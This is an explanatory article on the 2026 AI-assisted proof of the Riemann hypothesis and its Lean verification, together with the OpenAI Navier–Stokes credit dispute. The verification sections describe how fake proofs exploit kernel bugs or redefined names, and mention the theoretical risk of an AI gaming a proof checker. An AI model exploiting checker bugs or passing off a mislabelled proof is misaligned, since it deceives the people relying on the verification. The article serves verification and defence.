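One version of the hypothesis was proved in the 1940s. It concerns equations in finite number systems, such as the remainders 0 to 6 that whole numbers leave when divided by 7. In that system, the equation *y*² = *x*³ + 1 has 11 solutions. One would expect about seven, and the theorem implies that the difference is at most 2√7, about 5.3.

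In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove such limits, by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros. If each zero counts three times, as 1 does in (*x* − 1)³, the polynomial has at most four different zeros. Alpöge describes the new proof as a descendant of Stepanov's, in a statement reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The difficulty was that mathematicians normally use derivatives to produce repeated zeros, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

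Alpöge dates the start of the work to 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released its hundreds of results. He recognised one of the arguments as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. He and Claude had already seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he steered them towards a similar situation for the primes. Claude then found a substitute for repeated zeros in theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift has the same effect as one more repetition. To control the primes up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. They had a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by 16 November.

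This was very different from the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. Torres recounts that Kakaes drew this contrast in Quanta Magazine. But the evidence about who did what is weaker than for the earlier zeta result, for which Anthropic published transcripts. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge warned that some of the timeline's descriptions paraphrase Claude's summaries of mathematics that he doesn't know well.

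Alpöge says that everything came together late on a Sunday night, and that he then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it. He said there was a constraint to respect but did not name it. He called the timing horrible, denied an unspecified cynical explanation for it, and said he could not bear to wait longer. The argument was still extremely long, and he thought it wrong to post a huge machine-written text that nobody could read, so he released only the Lean code.

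His announcement mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and many reports repeated the figure. Three days later he apologised and said the figure had been a joke, as Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« C’était une blague »*. He also admitted the code was full of junk, but stood by the proof.

### Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean?

Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly an AI-written one, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In the Lean Language Reference, Lean's developers put unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as code written to deceive.

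The first question is whether the formal statement matches the informal one, and no program can settle it. Buzzard's example is a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, and this file makes the same mistake:

```
import Mathlib

def FermatStatement : Prop :=
  ∀ k : ℕ, 3 ≤ k → ¬∃ x y z : ℕ, x ^ k + y ^ k = z ^ k
```

The statement in this definition is false. It seems to express that *x*ᵏ + *y*ᵏ never equals *z*ᵏ when *k* is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the definition, because a statement can be well formed without being true, and would reject only an attempt to prove it.

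The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already contained a definition of it. This is an equivalent version:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (∀ k : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (k + 1)) → s ≠ 1 →
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, for every complex number `s`, if the zeta function is zero at `s`, `s` is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and `s` is not 1, then the real part of `s` is 1/2. The second condition excludes the trivial zeros, which would otherwise make the statement false. Because ℕ starts at 0, `k + 1` in that condition runs through 1, 2, 3 and so on. The third condition excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value. Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one at 1, and the condition prevents that value from affecting the hypothesis.

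Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe this work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, which appeared more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the definition to make the proof easier. They also used Mathlib's definitions to prove known results, such as Dirichlet's 1837 theorem on primes in sequences like 3, 7, 11, 15. A wrong definition would probably have hindered those proofs.

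Other statements are much harder to judge. Buzzard says that one formal version of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all. The strongest evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code could prove the theorem from them.

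Sometimes the code does not contain the theorem in the paper's title. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among the 290 OpenAI results from October that came with Lean code. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader could still be misled.

### Does the code compile?

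Compiling a Lean project means having Lean process every file and check every proof in it. This requires a lot of hardware but no judgement. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran it in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, because unknown code could in theory delete files. The computer ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof compiled on that machine.

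According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), Sutherland had compiled all 175,187 files without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. By the next day dozens of people had compiled the proof too, and the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that everyone had obtained the same exported proof.

Compiling is not enough to establish a Lean proof, because code containing `sorry` or extra axioms can also compile, and Lean has a debugging option that skips the kernel's check. Sutherland therefore listed the axioms behind the main theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones. He also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files in the project were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies, which rules out a doctored library.

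### Does the code prove that statement?

A proof can compile, use no unusual axioms and still prove something else under a familiar name. This invented file shows how:

```
import Mathlib

namespace Proof

def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := 1 + 1 = 2

theorem main : RiemannHypothesis := by
  norm_num [RiemannHypothesis]

end Proof
```

The last theorem appears to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the file has redefined that name, so the theorem only proves that 1 + 1 = 2. A reader would notice this in such a short file but could easily miss it in 17 million lines.

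A program called `comparator` detects when a long Lean project proves a different theorem from the one intended. Someone who trusts neither the code nor its author writes a short challenge file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. Comparator then checks that the theorem in the long project has the same statement and rests on the same definitions. Its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists the conditions for trusting the result. For instance, the code must not be able to escape the sandbox, and at least one of the kernels that check the proof must be correct.

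The community wrote such a file for the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent tools, comparator and con-leche's `--compare` mode, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement. By the evening of 20 November con-leche had finished, but Sutherland was still waiting for comparator, which was slow. Both had succeeded by the time the communities issued their certificate the next day.

### Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

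If the kernel has a bug, it may accept a proof of something false. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a complete formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI help. The conjecture, which nobody has disproved, states that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because that version had an unrelated bug. The developers fixed the kernel an hour after receiving a report, and de Moura concluded that independent checkers still work as long as people use current versions.

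*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated another bug with a tiny fake proof that every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 accepted. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with version 4.33.1, the version its files use, so compiling alone would not have shown that the proof was correct.

The remedy is to export the finished proof as plain data, in which no code can run, and give it to several different checkers:

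| Checker | What sets it apart | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Written in C++ | Accepted |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey's independent kernel, in Rust | Accepted, in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro's version of the official kernel | Accepted, with a higher step limit for five files |
| con-leche | Written in Lean, with a formal proof that it is consistent | Accepted, in just over three minutes on 64 threads |
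| con-ron | A translation of con-leche into Rust | Accepted |

The proof about con-leche assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is free of contradictions. If it is, the checking method will never accept a proof of a false statement. This answers worries about Lean's logic as well as about programming mistakes. De Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) that the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have a bug. Con-ron reduces this risk because it goes through a different compiler, which is very unlikely to have the same bug.

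Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its consistency under the supervision of Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, so models from the same family produced both the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it. This is less of a concern because others can check the consistency proof, which is itself formal, and because Bailey's nanoda also accepted the Riemann proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner considers the danger of an AI cheating in this way theoretical so far. He has never seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

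On the first day, the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined the Riemann proof because they could not handle one type of definition in it. They gave no verdict, although someone skimming the logs might mistake this for a rejection. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof.

With the exported proof, nobody needs to repeat the slow compilation. Sutherland's instructions require about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space, and con-leche alone needs about half that memory. That is too much for a referee's laptop, though a university department can manage it.

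### The generalised hypothesis and the 76,000-line proof

The communities' certificate covered only the original hypothesis. Alpöge's code contains five main theorems, including the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. He expects the method to extend to wider families of functions, but the code does not cover them. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, explained why the five formal statements have the intended meaning and ran the other checks with Claude Code. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), he reports that every file compiled and was accepted by the official kernel, and that nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results on which the theorems depend.

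On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. One edition has about 76,000 lines, and another, meant to be easier to read, has about 300,000. The shorter edition is about as long as Anthropic's formal proof that VP ≠ VNP. The rewrite shows that most of the original 17 million lines were unnecessary, as Alpöge had admitted, and that the length of a first machine-written proof is a poor measure of the theorem's difficulty.

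The shorter version was also easier to check. Rubinstein's team ran comparator with all six kernels that come with Lean, including two builds of the official one, and the check passed after five hours. They ran it without the sandbox, which their computers did not allow, but Sutherland repeated the test with the sandbox and got the same result.

### When the formal proof and the paper differ

Buzzard's questions concern only the formal proof, not a paper that comes with it. In October 2026 Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, a successful check may reveal nothing about the written argument. According to Torres's summary, they show that the Lean proof OpenAI released with its Navier–Stokes solution does not correspond to the written one.

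An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a paper sets out to prove that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 3 for every whole number *n*. It first states a general rule, that *n*ᵏ − *n* is divisible by *k* for every odd *k*, and then takes *k* = 3. An AI asked to formalise the paper cannot prove the rule, so it checks the three possible remainders of *n* on division by 3 instead. Lean accepts this proof, and the theorem is true. But the paper's rule is false, since 2⁹ − 2 = 510 is not divisible by 9. Mathematicians often reuse the steps of a proof as well as its conclusion, and someone who relied on this rule elsewhere could get wrong results.

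To guard against this, a specialist has to compare the paper's main steps with the lemmas in the Lean code. None of the checkers does this. Torres notes that the problem didn't arise for the Riemann proof because there was no paper to compare. It will arise with every written explanation, especially one that an AI helps to write.

### How far people have digested a proof

On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao wrote about three AI-assisted results and ordered them by how "digested" they were, which roughly means how far people had absorbed the argument. Torres gives the order:

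1. A proof that a fluid without friction can develop a breakdown when nothing pushes on it, which people could read.
2. A similar proof for fluids with friction, which people could read but which was incomplete.
3. The generalised Riemann hypothesis, which existed only in Lean.

The proof that people understand best may not be the most certain. Only the third proof had a complete computer check from the outset, and within a day it was probably the safest of the three to rely on, though readers could already learn something from the other two.

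A fourth proof, also of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, appeared that day. Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page draft without AI, and the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. After Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted the draft about a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had written in about problems they had found in the argument with the help of various AI models.

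Mowshowitz notes that by Masullo's own account the draft was far from ready, so it is no surprise that readers found problems, and these need not be fatal. Readers with AI models needed only hours to raise objections to 940 pages of specialist mathematics, work that would once have taken referees months. But a model can misread an argument, so someone still has to decide whether each objection is right, a judgment that isn't needed when Lean checks a finished formal proof.

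### The first attempts to explain the proof

Tao's first impression was that the proof draws on much of the Langlands programme, a web of conjectured and proven links between number theory and other fields. The mathematician Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that it uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years. Alpöge was more hopeful and thought that others would soon simplify the argument greatly. The code did shrink within five days, but the shorter version does not explain the proof. Alpöge intends to learn the parts he does not understand and then write the proof up properly.

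Rubinstein has made the most detailed attempt so far. With Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, he wrote a guide to the proof for the zeta function alone, in the style of classical number theory. The first version, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over the primes and their powers. It reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses, works through the simplest case in full, and lists the published results that the Lean code uses.

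The guide gives no complete written proof of any of the 13, and Lean's certificate does not cover them unless someone shows that each one corresponds to a statement the code proves. As in the example of *n*³ − *n*, one of them could be false as written even though the Riemann hypothesis is true. Radar Digital reported on 25 November, in *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), that there was still no complete explanation for human readers and that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet recognised the proof.

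## Deciding who deserves credit: the Navier–Stokes dispute

Lean can certify that a proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from. The dispute over OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, released on 8 September 2026, was mostly about the source of the ideas. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge had spent about a year on closely related equations, and Buckmaster published an account of how OpenAI had come to work on the same problem. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, so neither company is neutral.

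### An easier case: ten Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Two mathematicians had found these results in published papers with ChatGPT's help. Bloom replied that "open" on his website means only that he does not know of a solution, and Weil deleted the post.

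The mistake was easy to correct because each solution was in a dated paper under its author's name. Those authors deserved credit for the mathematics, and the people who had searched with GPT-5 deserved some credit for finding the papers.

Credit was harder to assign in a January 2026 case. OpenAI and the AI company Harmonic said that their systems had solved an Erdős problem, but some mathematicians thought the result resembled earlier human work, according to TechSpot. The new and older proofs were all public, so comparing them could still show how much was new. In the Navier–Stokes case, some of the relevant work was unpublished, and drafts of it had passed through OpenAI's software.

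### What the problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. For a fluid of constant density they are:

```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f
∇·u = 0
```

Here *u* is the velocity at each point and moment. The left side of the first line is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side gives the causes: differences in the pressure *p*, friction inside the fluid (ν is its viscosity), and any outside force *f*, such as stirring. The second line means the fluid cannot be compressed. Without the friction term, these become the Euler equations.

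The question is whether a motion that starts smoothly can blow up, meaning that the speed grows without limit within a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a blow-up would mean that the equations stop describing the fluid at that point. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, listed four statements and asked for a proof of any one of them:

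| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth start stays smooth for ever |
| B | A box that repeats in every direction | None | Every smooth start stays smooth for ever |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Allowed, if smooth | At least one smooth start breaks down |
| D | A box that repeats in every direction | Allowed, if smooth | At least one smooth start breaks down |

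OpenAI proved C and D in September. A and B concern only fluids with no external force, so they could still have been true after that result. The fluid in OpenAI's example starts at rest. A smooth force sets it moving, and a vortex forms that spirals inwards and stretches, becoming ever thinner and faster, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

Without the requirement that the force be smooth, the problem would be trivial, because anyone could write down a motion that blows up and define the force as whatever produces it. In a toy equation, the rate of change of a speed *v* is *v*² + *f*, where *f* is the force. To get *v* = 2/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at time 1, the force has to be −2/(1 − *t*)², which also becomes infinite and so isn't smooth. But if *v* = 1/(1 − *t*) + (1 − *t*), the speed still becomes infinite at time 1 while the force stays between −4 and −3. At time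 0.9, for example, the speed is 10.1, its rate of change is 99 and *v*² is 102.01, so the force is −3.01. OpenAI describes the same sort of balance in the fluid, where the terms of the equation become huge but nearly cancel, leaving a smooth force.

In the toy equation the force is unnecessary, because *v* = 1/(1 − *t*) blows up without one. Scientific American explains that most experts assumed the force was unnecessary for fluids too, and usually left *f* out of the problem. OpenAI's proof did not confirm that assumption. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported on 21 September that the result seemed eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". OpenAI says it does not plan to claim the money.

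### How OpenAI's agents reached the proof

OpenAI gives an unusually detailed account of the run:

1. On 1 September OpenAI researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They had been training a new model since 28 August, and they set it to work on all the open ones and a few other questions.
2. They gave different versions of each problem to different groups of agents. For Navier–Stokes, some groups worked on A or B and others on C or D. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
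3. One of the "easier" questions was whether the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that they can.
4. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof.
5. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, collected the most useful findings of each group, and the researchers used them to prompt the other groups.
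6. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the launch, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

The Navier–Stokes work produced about 130 billion output tokens, more than 4,000 times as many as Claude's result on the zeros of the zeta function. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI does not report that its staff supplied any mathematics, but the staff chose the problems, divided the agents into groups, noticed which result was promising and decided what each group should learn from the others.

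### The method and the dates

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a way to make fluids blow up under an outside force. According to Tao, the strategy starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, localised ripple. The flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until it dominates, just before the blow-up. The next, finer ripple then grows in the same way. The ripples barely disturb the larger flow beneath them, which keeps the calculation manageable. For the Euler equations, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could make this work only with a force that was not fully smooth.

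Alpöge and Buckmaster set out to make the force smooth. The order of events, from Buckmaster's public statement and OpenAI's announcement, was as follows:

- About September 2025: Buckmaster and Alpöge took up the method, with help from language models. Progress was slow for most of a year.
- 15 August 2026: They obtained a blow-up of the Euler equations with a smooth force, and a week later had verified it in Lean.
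- 1 September: OpenAI heard the rumour and launched its agents.
- 3 September: Alpöge had received tips that news of their progress had reached OpenAI, and Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician there. The reply asked for details, to avoid competing, and offered computing power.
- 5 September: OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof.
- 6 September: After the Lean check, OpenAI researchers told Buckmaster about the proof.
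- 7 September: Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results for three sets of equations, including Euler, and Buckmaster published the statement.
- 8 September: OpenAI released its proof.

OpenAI's account of its contact with Buckmaster and Alpöge begins on 6 September and leaves out the emails of 3 September. Otherwise the two sides largely agree on the sequence of events. OpenAI accepts that a rumour prompted its effort and that it later realised the rumour was about the pair. The two sides disagree about how much the company knew beyond the rumour.

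### The case for influence

Buckmaster's main argument is that OpenAI's proof took a route that almost nobody else was using. Most mathematicians ignored the force, and he thinks a team starting from the problem statement would not reach C and D within days through Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's ideas. Live Science quotes him: "When I heard 'forced,' it was a bright red flag."

The pair had also used Codex throughout the project, so their drafts had been on OpenAI's systems. Buckmaster says he asked twice in the calls about the use of this data, was told that the model had not looked up user data, and got no answer on whether the model had been trained on their sessions. OpenAI later wrote that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

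His trust also weakened because OpenAI's description of the run changed. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI first said that the model had been given only the problem statement and that people had contributed very little. During the calls he learned that a team had been involved, had started with easier problems and had used an enormous amount of computing. OpenAI's published account confirms the later version.

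Buckmaster also wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and was not accusing anyone. Some coverage omitted this and reported that he had accused the company of adopting the pair's method.

The two sides also disagree about an offer of authorship. Buckmaster says Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI proposed that Buckmaster write up the Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge, and complained about Alpöge's employer. In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denies trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work but apologises for one remark. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority. These talks are relevant to OpenAI's conduct but are not evidence of where the proof came from.

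### The case for independence

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof" (Howlett, 2026, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*).

Several facts support this. The rumour was wrong about the mathematics, since the pair had solved a problem about the Euler equations and neither of the two Millennium problems. On 6 September OpenAI still believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, which would be odd if it had been reading their drafts. The email of 3 September, as Buckmaster reproduces it, did not identify the problem they had solved. Statements C and D are in the official description, so OpenAI needed no inside knowledge to give them to some of the agents.

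The results on the Euler equations also differ. OpenAI's agents found a blow-up without an outside force, which is a stronger result than a blow-up with a smooth force because zero force is itself smooth. The pair did not have this result, so the agents could not have copied it from them.

Buckmaster's point about speed is weaker than it looks. If 10,000 agents had all run for the full 88 hours, they would have done about a century of continuous work, although OpenAI moved many of them to the problem only partway through. The agents could also find the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa online. Such a quick result is less surprising from a search on this scale than it would be from a few people working for a week.

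### What outsiders have added

According to Howlett's report, Bubeck said that OpenAI's model had solved Euler by totally different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge, but the Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to theirs. Even the Euler proof broadly resembles the earlier work. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* describes adding a localised ripple to a flow, letting the flow amplify it, and using the amplified ripple to amplify the next one. The paper cites several works by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and notes that they too used one layer of rotating fluid to amplify a smaller one. It also develops its own techniques to avoid relying on an external force.

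Comparing the Navier–Stokes proofs in detail is harder, partly because OpenAI's Lean proof does not match its written proof, as Hansen (2026) shows in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*.

The Quomodocumque blog post *Finite-time blowup* reports that Tao had remarked, before OpenAI's announcement, that the pair's method did not seem far, in principle, from a blow-up for Navier–Stokes. So an expert could see the next step as soon as the Euler result was public. This makes it more plausible that strong models could take that step, and it also shows how valuable early access to the Euler result would have been.

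The similarities between the two efforts most likely come from the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which both teams had access to and cite. No public evidence shows that the pair's drafts reached OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI holds the evidence that could rule it out, such as a record of the model's training data.

Both sides agree that the earlier authors deserve much of the credit. According to ChatSlide's *OpenAI Cracked Navier-Stokes*, Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa should win a Fields Medal, and Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

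### Blow-up without a force: the November results

On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster presented two new results that use no outside force. Tao (2026) describes both in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

With Matei Coiculescu, they proved that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without an external force, and formalised the proof in Lean. OpenAI had already announced a proof in September, but the three explained theirs more carefully.

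The Navier–Stokes paper, by Alpöge and Buckmaster alone, goes further than OpenAI's. A blow-up without a force would make A and B false, and it is the result many mathematicians had wanted. Tao describes the strategy as one of the expected ones. A computer first finds an approximate flow that keeps repeating the same pattern on a smaller and smaller scale, and the proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. In a simple example of this kind of argument, 1.414 squared is below 2 and 1.415 squared is above 2. An exact square root of 2 must therefore lie between 1.414 and 1.415, even though nobody has written out all its digits.

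Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the paper has 79 pages and comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean. The Lean code assumes that an approximate flow with the required properties exists. As of 21 November, the authors had not released the file containing this flow or the separate calculation that bounds its rounding errors. Until others can check both, the computer check establishes only that the theorem follows from the assumption. Tao also thought that the paper needed more work to become a proper written proof.

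Buckmaster explained the state of the paper on social media: "After last time, we couldn't risk waiting." The September papers had also come out early, and Buckmaster apologised for their quality, so the rivalry has twice left readers with a less clear proof. It has also raised the reverse question of whether the pair learned from OpenAI's Euler proof, which had been public for about ten weeks by November. The pair's Navier–Stokes strategy gives less reason to suspect this, because it is quite different from OpenAI's.

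### Tracing an idea to its source

Two groups often make the same discovery independently, and AI makes this more likely because the labs train similar models on much the same literature. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP may be an example. But a shared rumour can also lead to near-simultaneous results, because believing that a problem has a solution helps a great deal in finding one. In 1939 George Dantzig, then a student, arrived late to a statistics lecture, copied two unsolved problems from the blackboard and solved them, thinking that they were homework. OpenAI spent millions of dollars partly because it believed that a solution existed. A lab that acts on a rumour should acknowledge its source, as OpenAI did, even if it learned nothing about the method.

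Using someone's unpublished method is more serious, and records can often show whether it happened. If OpenAI's staff had steered the agents towards Buckmaster and Alpöge's method, the prompts should contain evidence of it. OpenAI offered to show the pair all of the prompts. Publishing them with timestamps would let everyone else judge too.

Prompts would not reveal ideas that a model had absorbed in training. A model can reproduce an argument from someone's draft without looking anything up and without anyone involved knowing. Removing names from the training data protects users' privacy, but it also removes the information needed to credit them, while their ideas can remain. Referees in the First Proof tests could recognise Schwartz's argument because Schwartz had published it, but if a draft is unpublished, only its authors could notice the resemblance.

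One useful test would be to repeat the run with a model whose training data ended before the pair had their Euler result in August 2026. If that model found the same route, the drafts were not necessary, though they might still have played a part in the original run. If it failed, that would be weak evidence of influence, since an older model might be less capable. The test would be expensive, and only OpenAI could repeat its own run exactly.

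Even if the model learned nothing from the drafts, the credit has to be divided among several parties:

| Contribution | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The strategy of amplifying ripples under an outside force | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, in published papers |
| The first blow-up of the Euler equations with a smooth force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with Claude and Codex |
| Choosing the problems, dividing the agents and passing on findings | OpenAI's staff |
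| The Navier–Stokes proof | Roughly 10,000 agents running on an internal model |
| The Lean version | GPT-6 Astra |

The two sides dispute whether the second row contributed anything to the fourth. The title page of OpenAI's paper doesn't settle this, because it lists only "OpenAI" as the author. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), signed by "a worried Belgian researcher", objects that this hides who contributed the strategy, the intermediate steps and the work done inside the company. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. That acknowledgement, however, names nobody a reader can ask. Tao thought the Riemann proof, otherwise the hardest to digest, at least had the advantage of a human author to talk to.

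*Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, one of Alpöge and Buckmaster's September papers, credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme at the start of its abstract and has a separate section on the use of AI.

Axios asks whether researchers can safely use labs' tools on unpublished discoveries. Researchers can easily reduce part of the risk by posting a cryptographic hash of a draft, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes at all. The hash reveals nothing about the draft's contents, but they can later release the draft and prove that it existed on the date they posted the hash. Alpöge and Buckmaster did this in November with the missing Navier–Stokes file. A hash can settle who had a result first, but not whether the other side had seen the draft.

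## Releasing AI-generated results: the proposed rules and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 1 August 2026, about five weeks before the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI released ten results from its Astra model, with a statement about how it had produced them. OpenAI wrote that claiming human authorship for proofs its system had generated would misrepresent how they came about, and that the company took responsibility for their correctness.

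Mathematicians expect a paper to credit earlier work as well as be correct. One of the ten results is a new limit on how densely balls can fill a space of many dimensions. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University complained that the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented it as new. The key step in the construction of a non-sofic group combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to cite these papers properly. He blamed the company's publicity, which had said that the ten problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI changed the wording and promised small updates to the paper.

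The announcement was also unclear about cost. A revised version gives roughly $2,000 as the total cost of the tokens behind the ten solutions. On the day of the release, the programmer Simon Willison, in the link blog *1st August 2026*, understood the figure as just under $2,000 for each result. He also noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. A month later theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten solutions. If the rumour is right and a failure cost as much as a success, each solution cost about 50 times the published figure.

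After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Peter Woit of Columbia University turned such complaints into a general proposal. *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026) suggested borrowing a rule from experimental science, where a paper has to describe the experiment as well as the result. Under this rule, anyone who uses AI agents to find a proof should explain in detail how they did it. Woit argued that others could then adopt the method, questions of priority would be easier to settle, and journals could treat the answer to a prompt like "solve problem X" differently from original human work.

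### How nine mathematicians came to advise the labs

On 21 September, OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It did not release the proofs. The same day, nine mathematicians introduced themselves as advisers to the AI industry in a guest post on Tao's blog, AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood.

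According to AGMAI's home page, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI had approached some of the nine about setting up an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to form an independent group instead, and invited the others to join. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, hosts the group. Wood told The Harvard Crimson (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026) that it would advise any AI company that needed it.

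Hairer's *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the group's independence. The members are unpaid. The institute provides their technical, legal and communications support, and nobody else takes part in their conversations. Apart from confidentiality, they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public. Hairer blamed a "torrent of misinformation" for the suspicion, but the suspicion was understandable, because the group's first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing results that OpenAI had announced that same day. InternetUA's *OpenAI залучила незалежну групу математиків для оцінки результатів ШІ* (2026), summarising a report in The Verge, adds that one of the nine members was among the mathematicians confused by how the group had formed.

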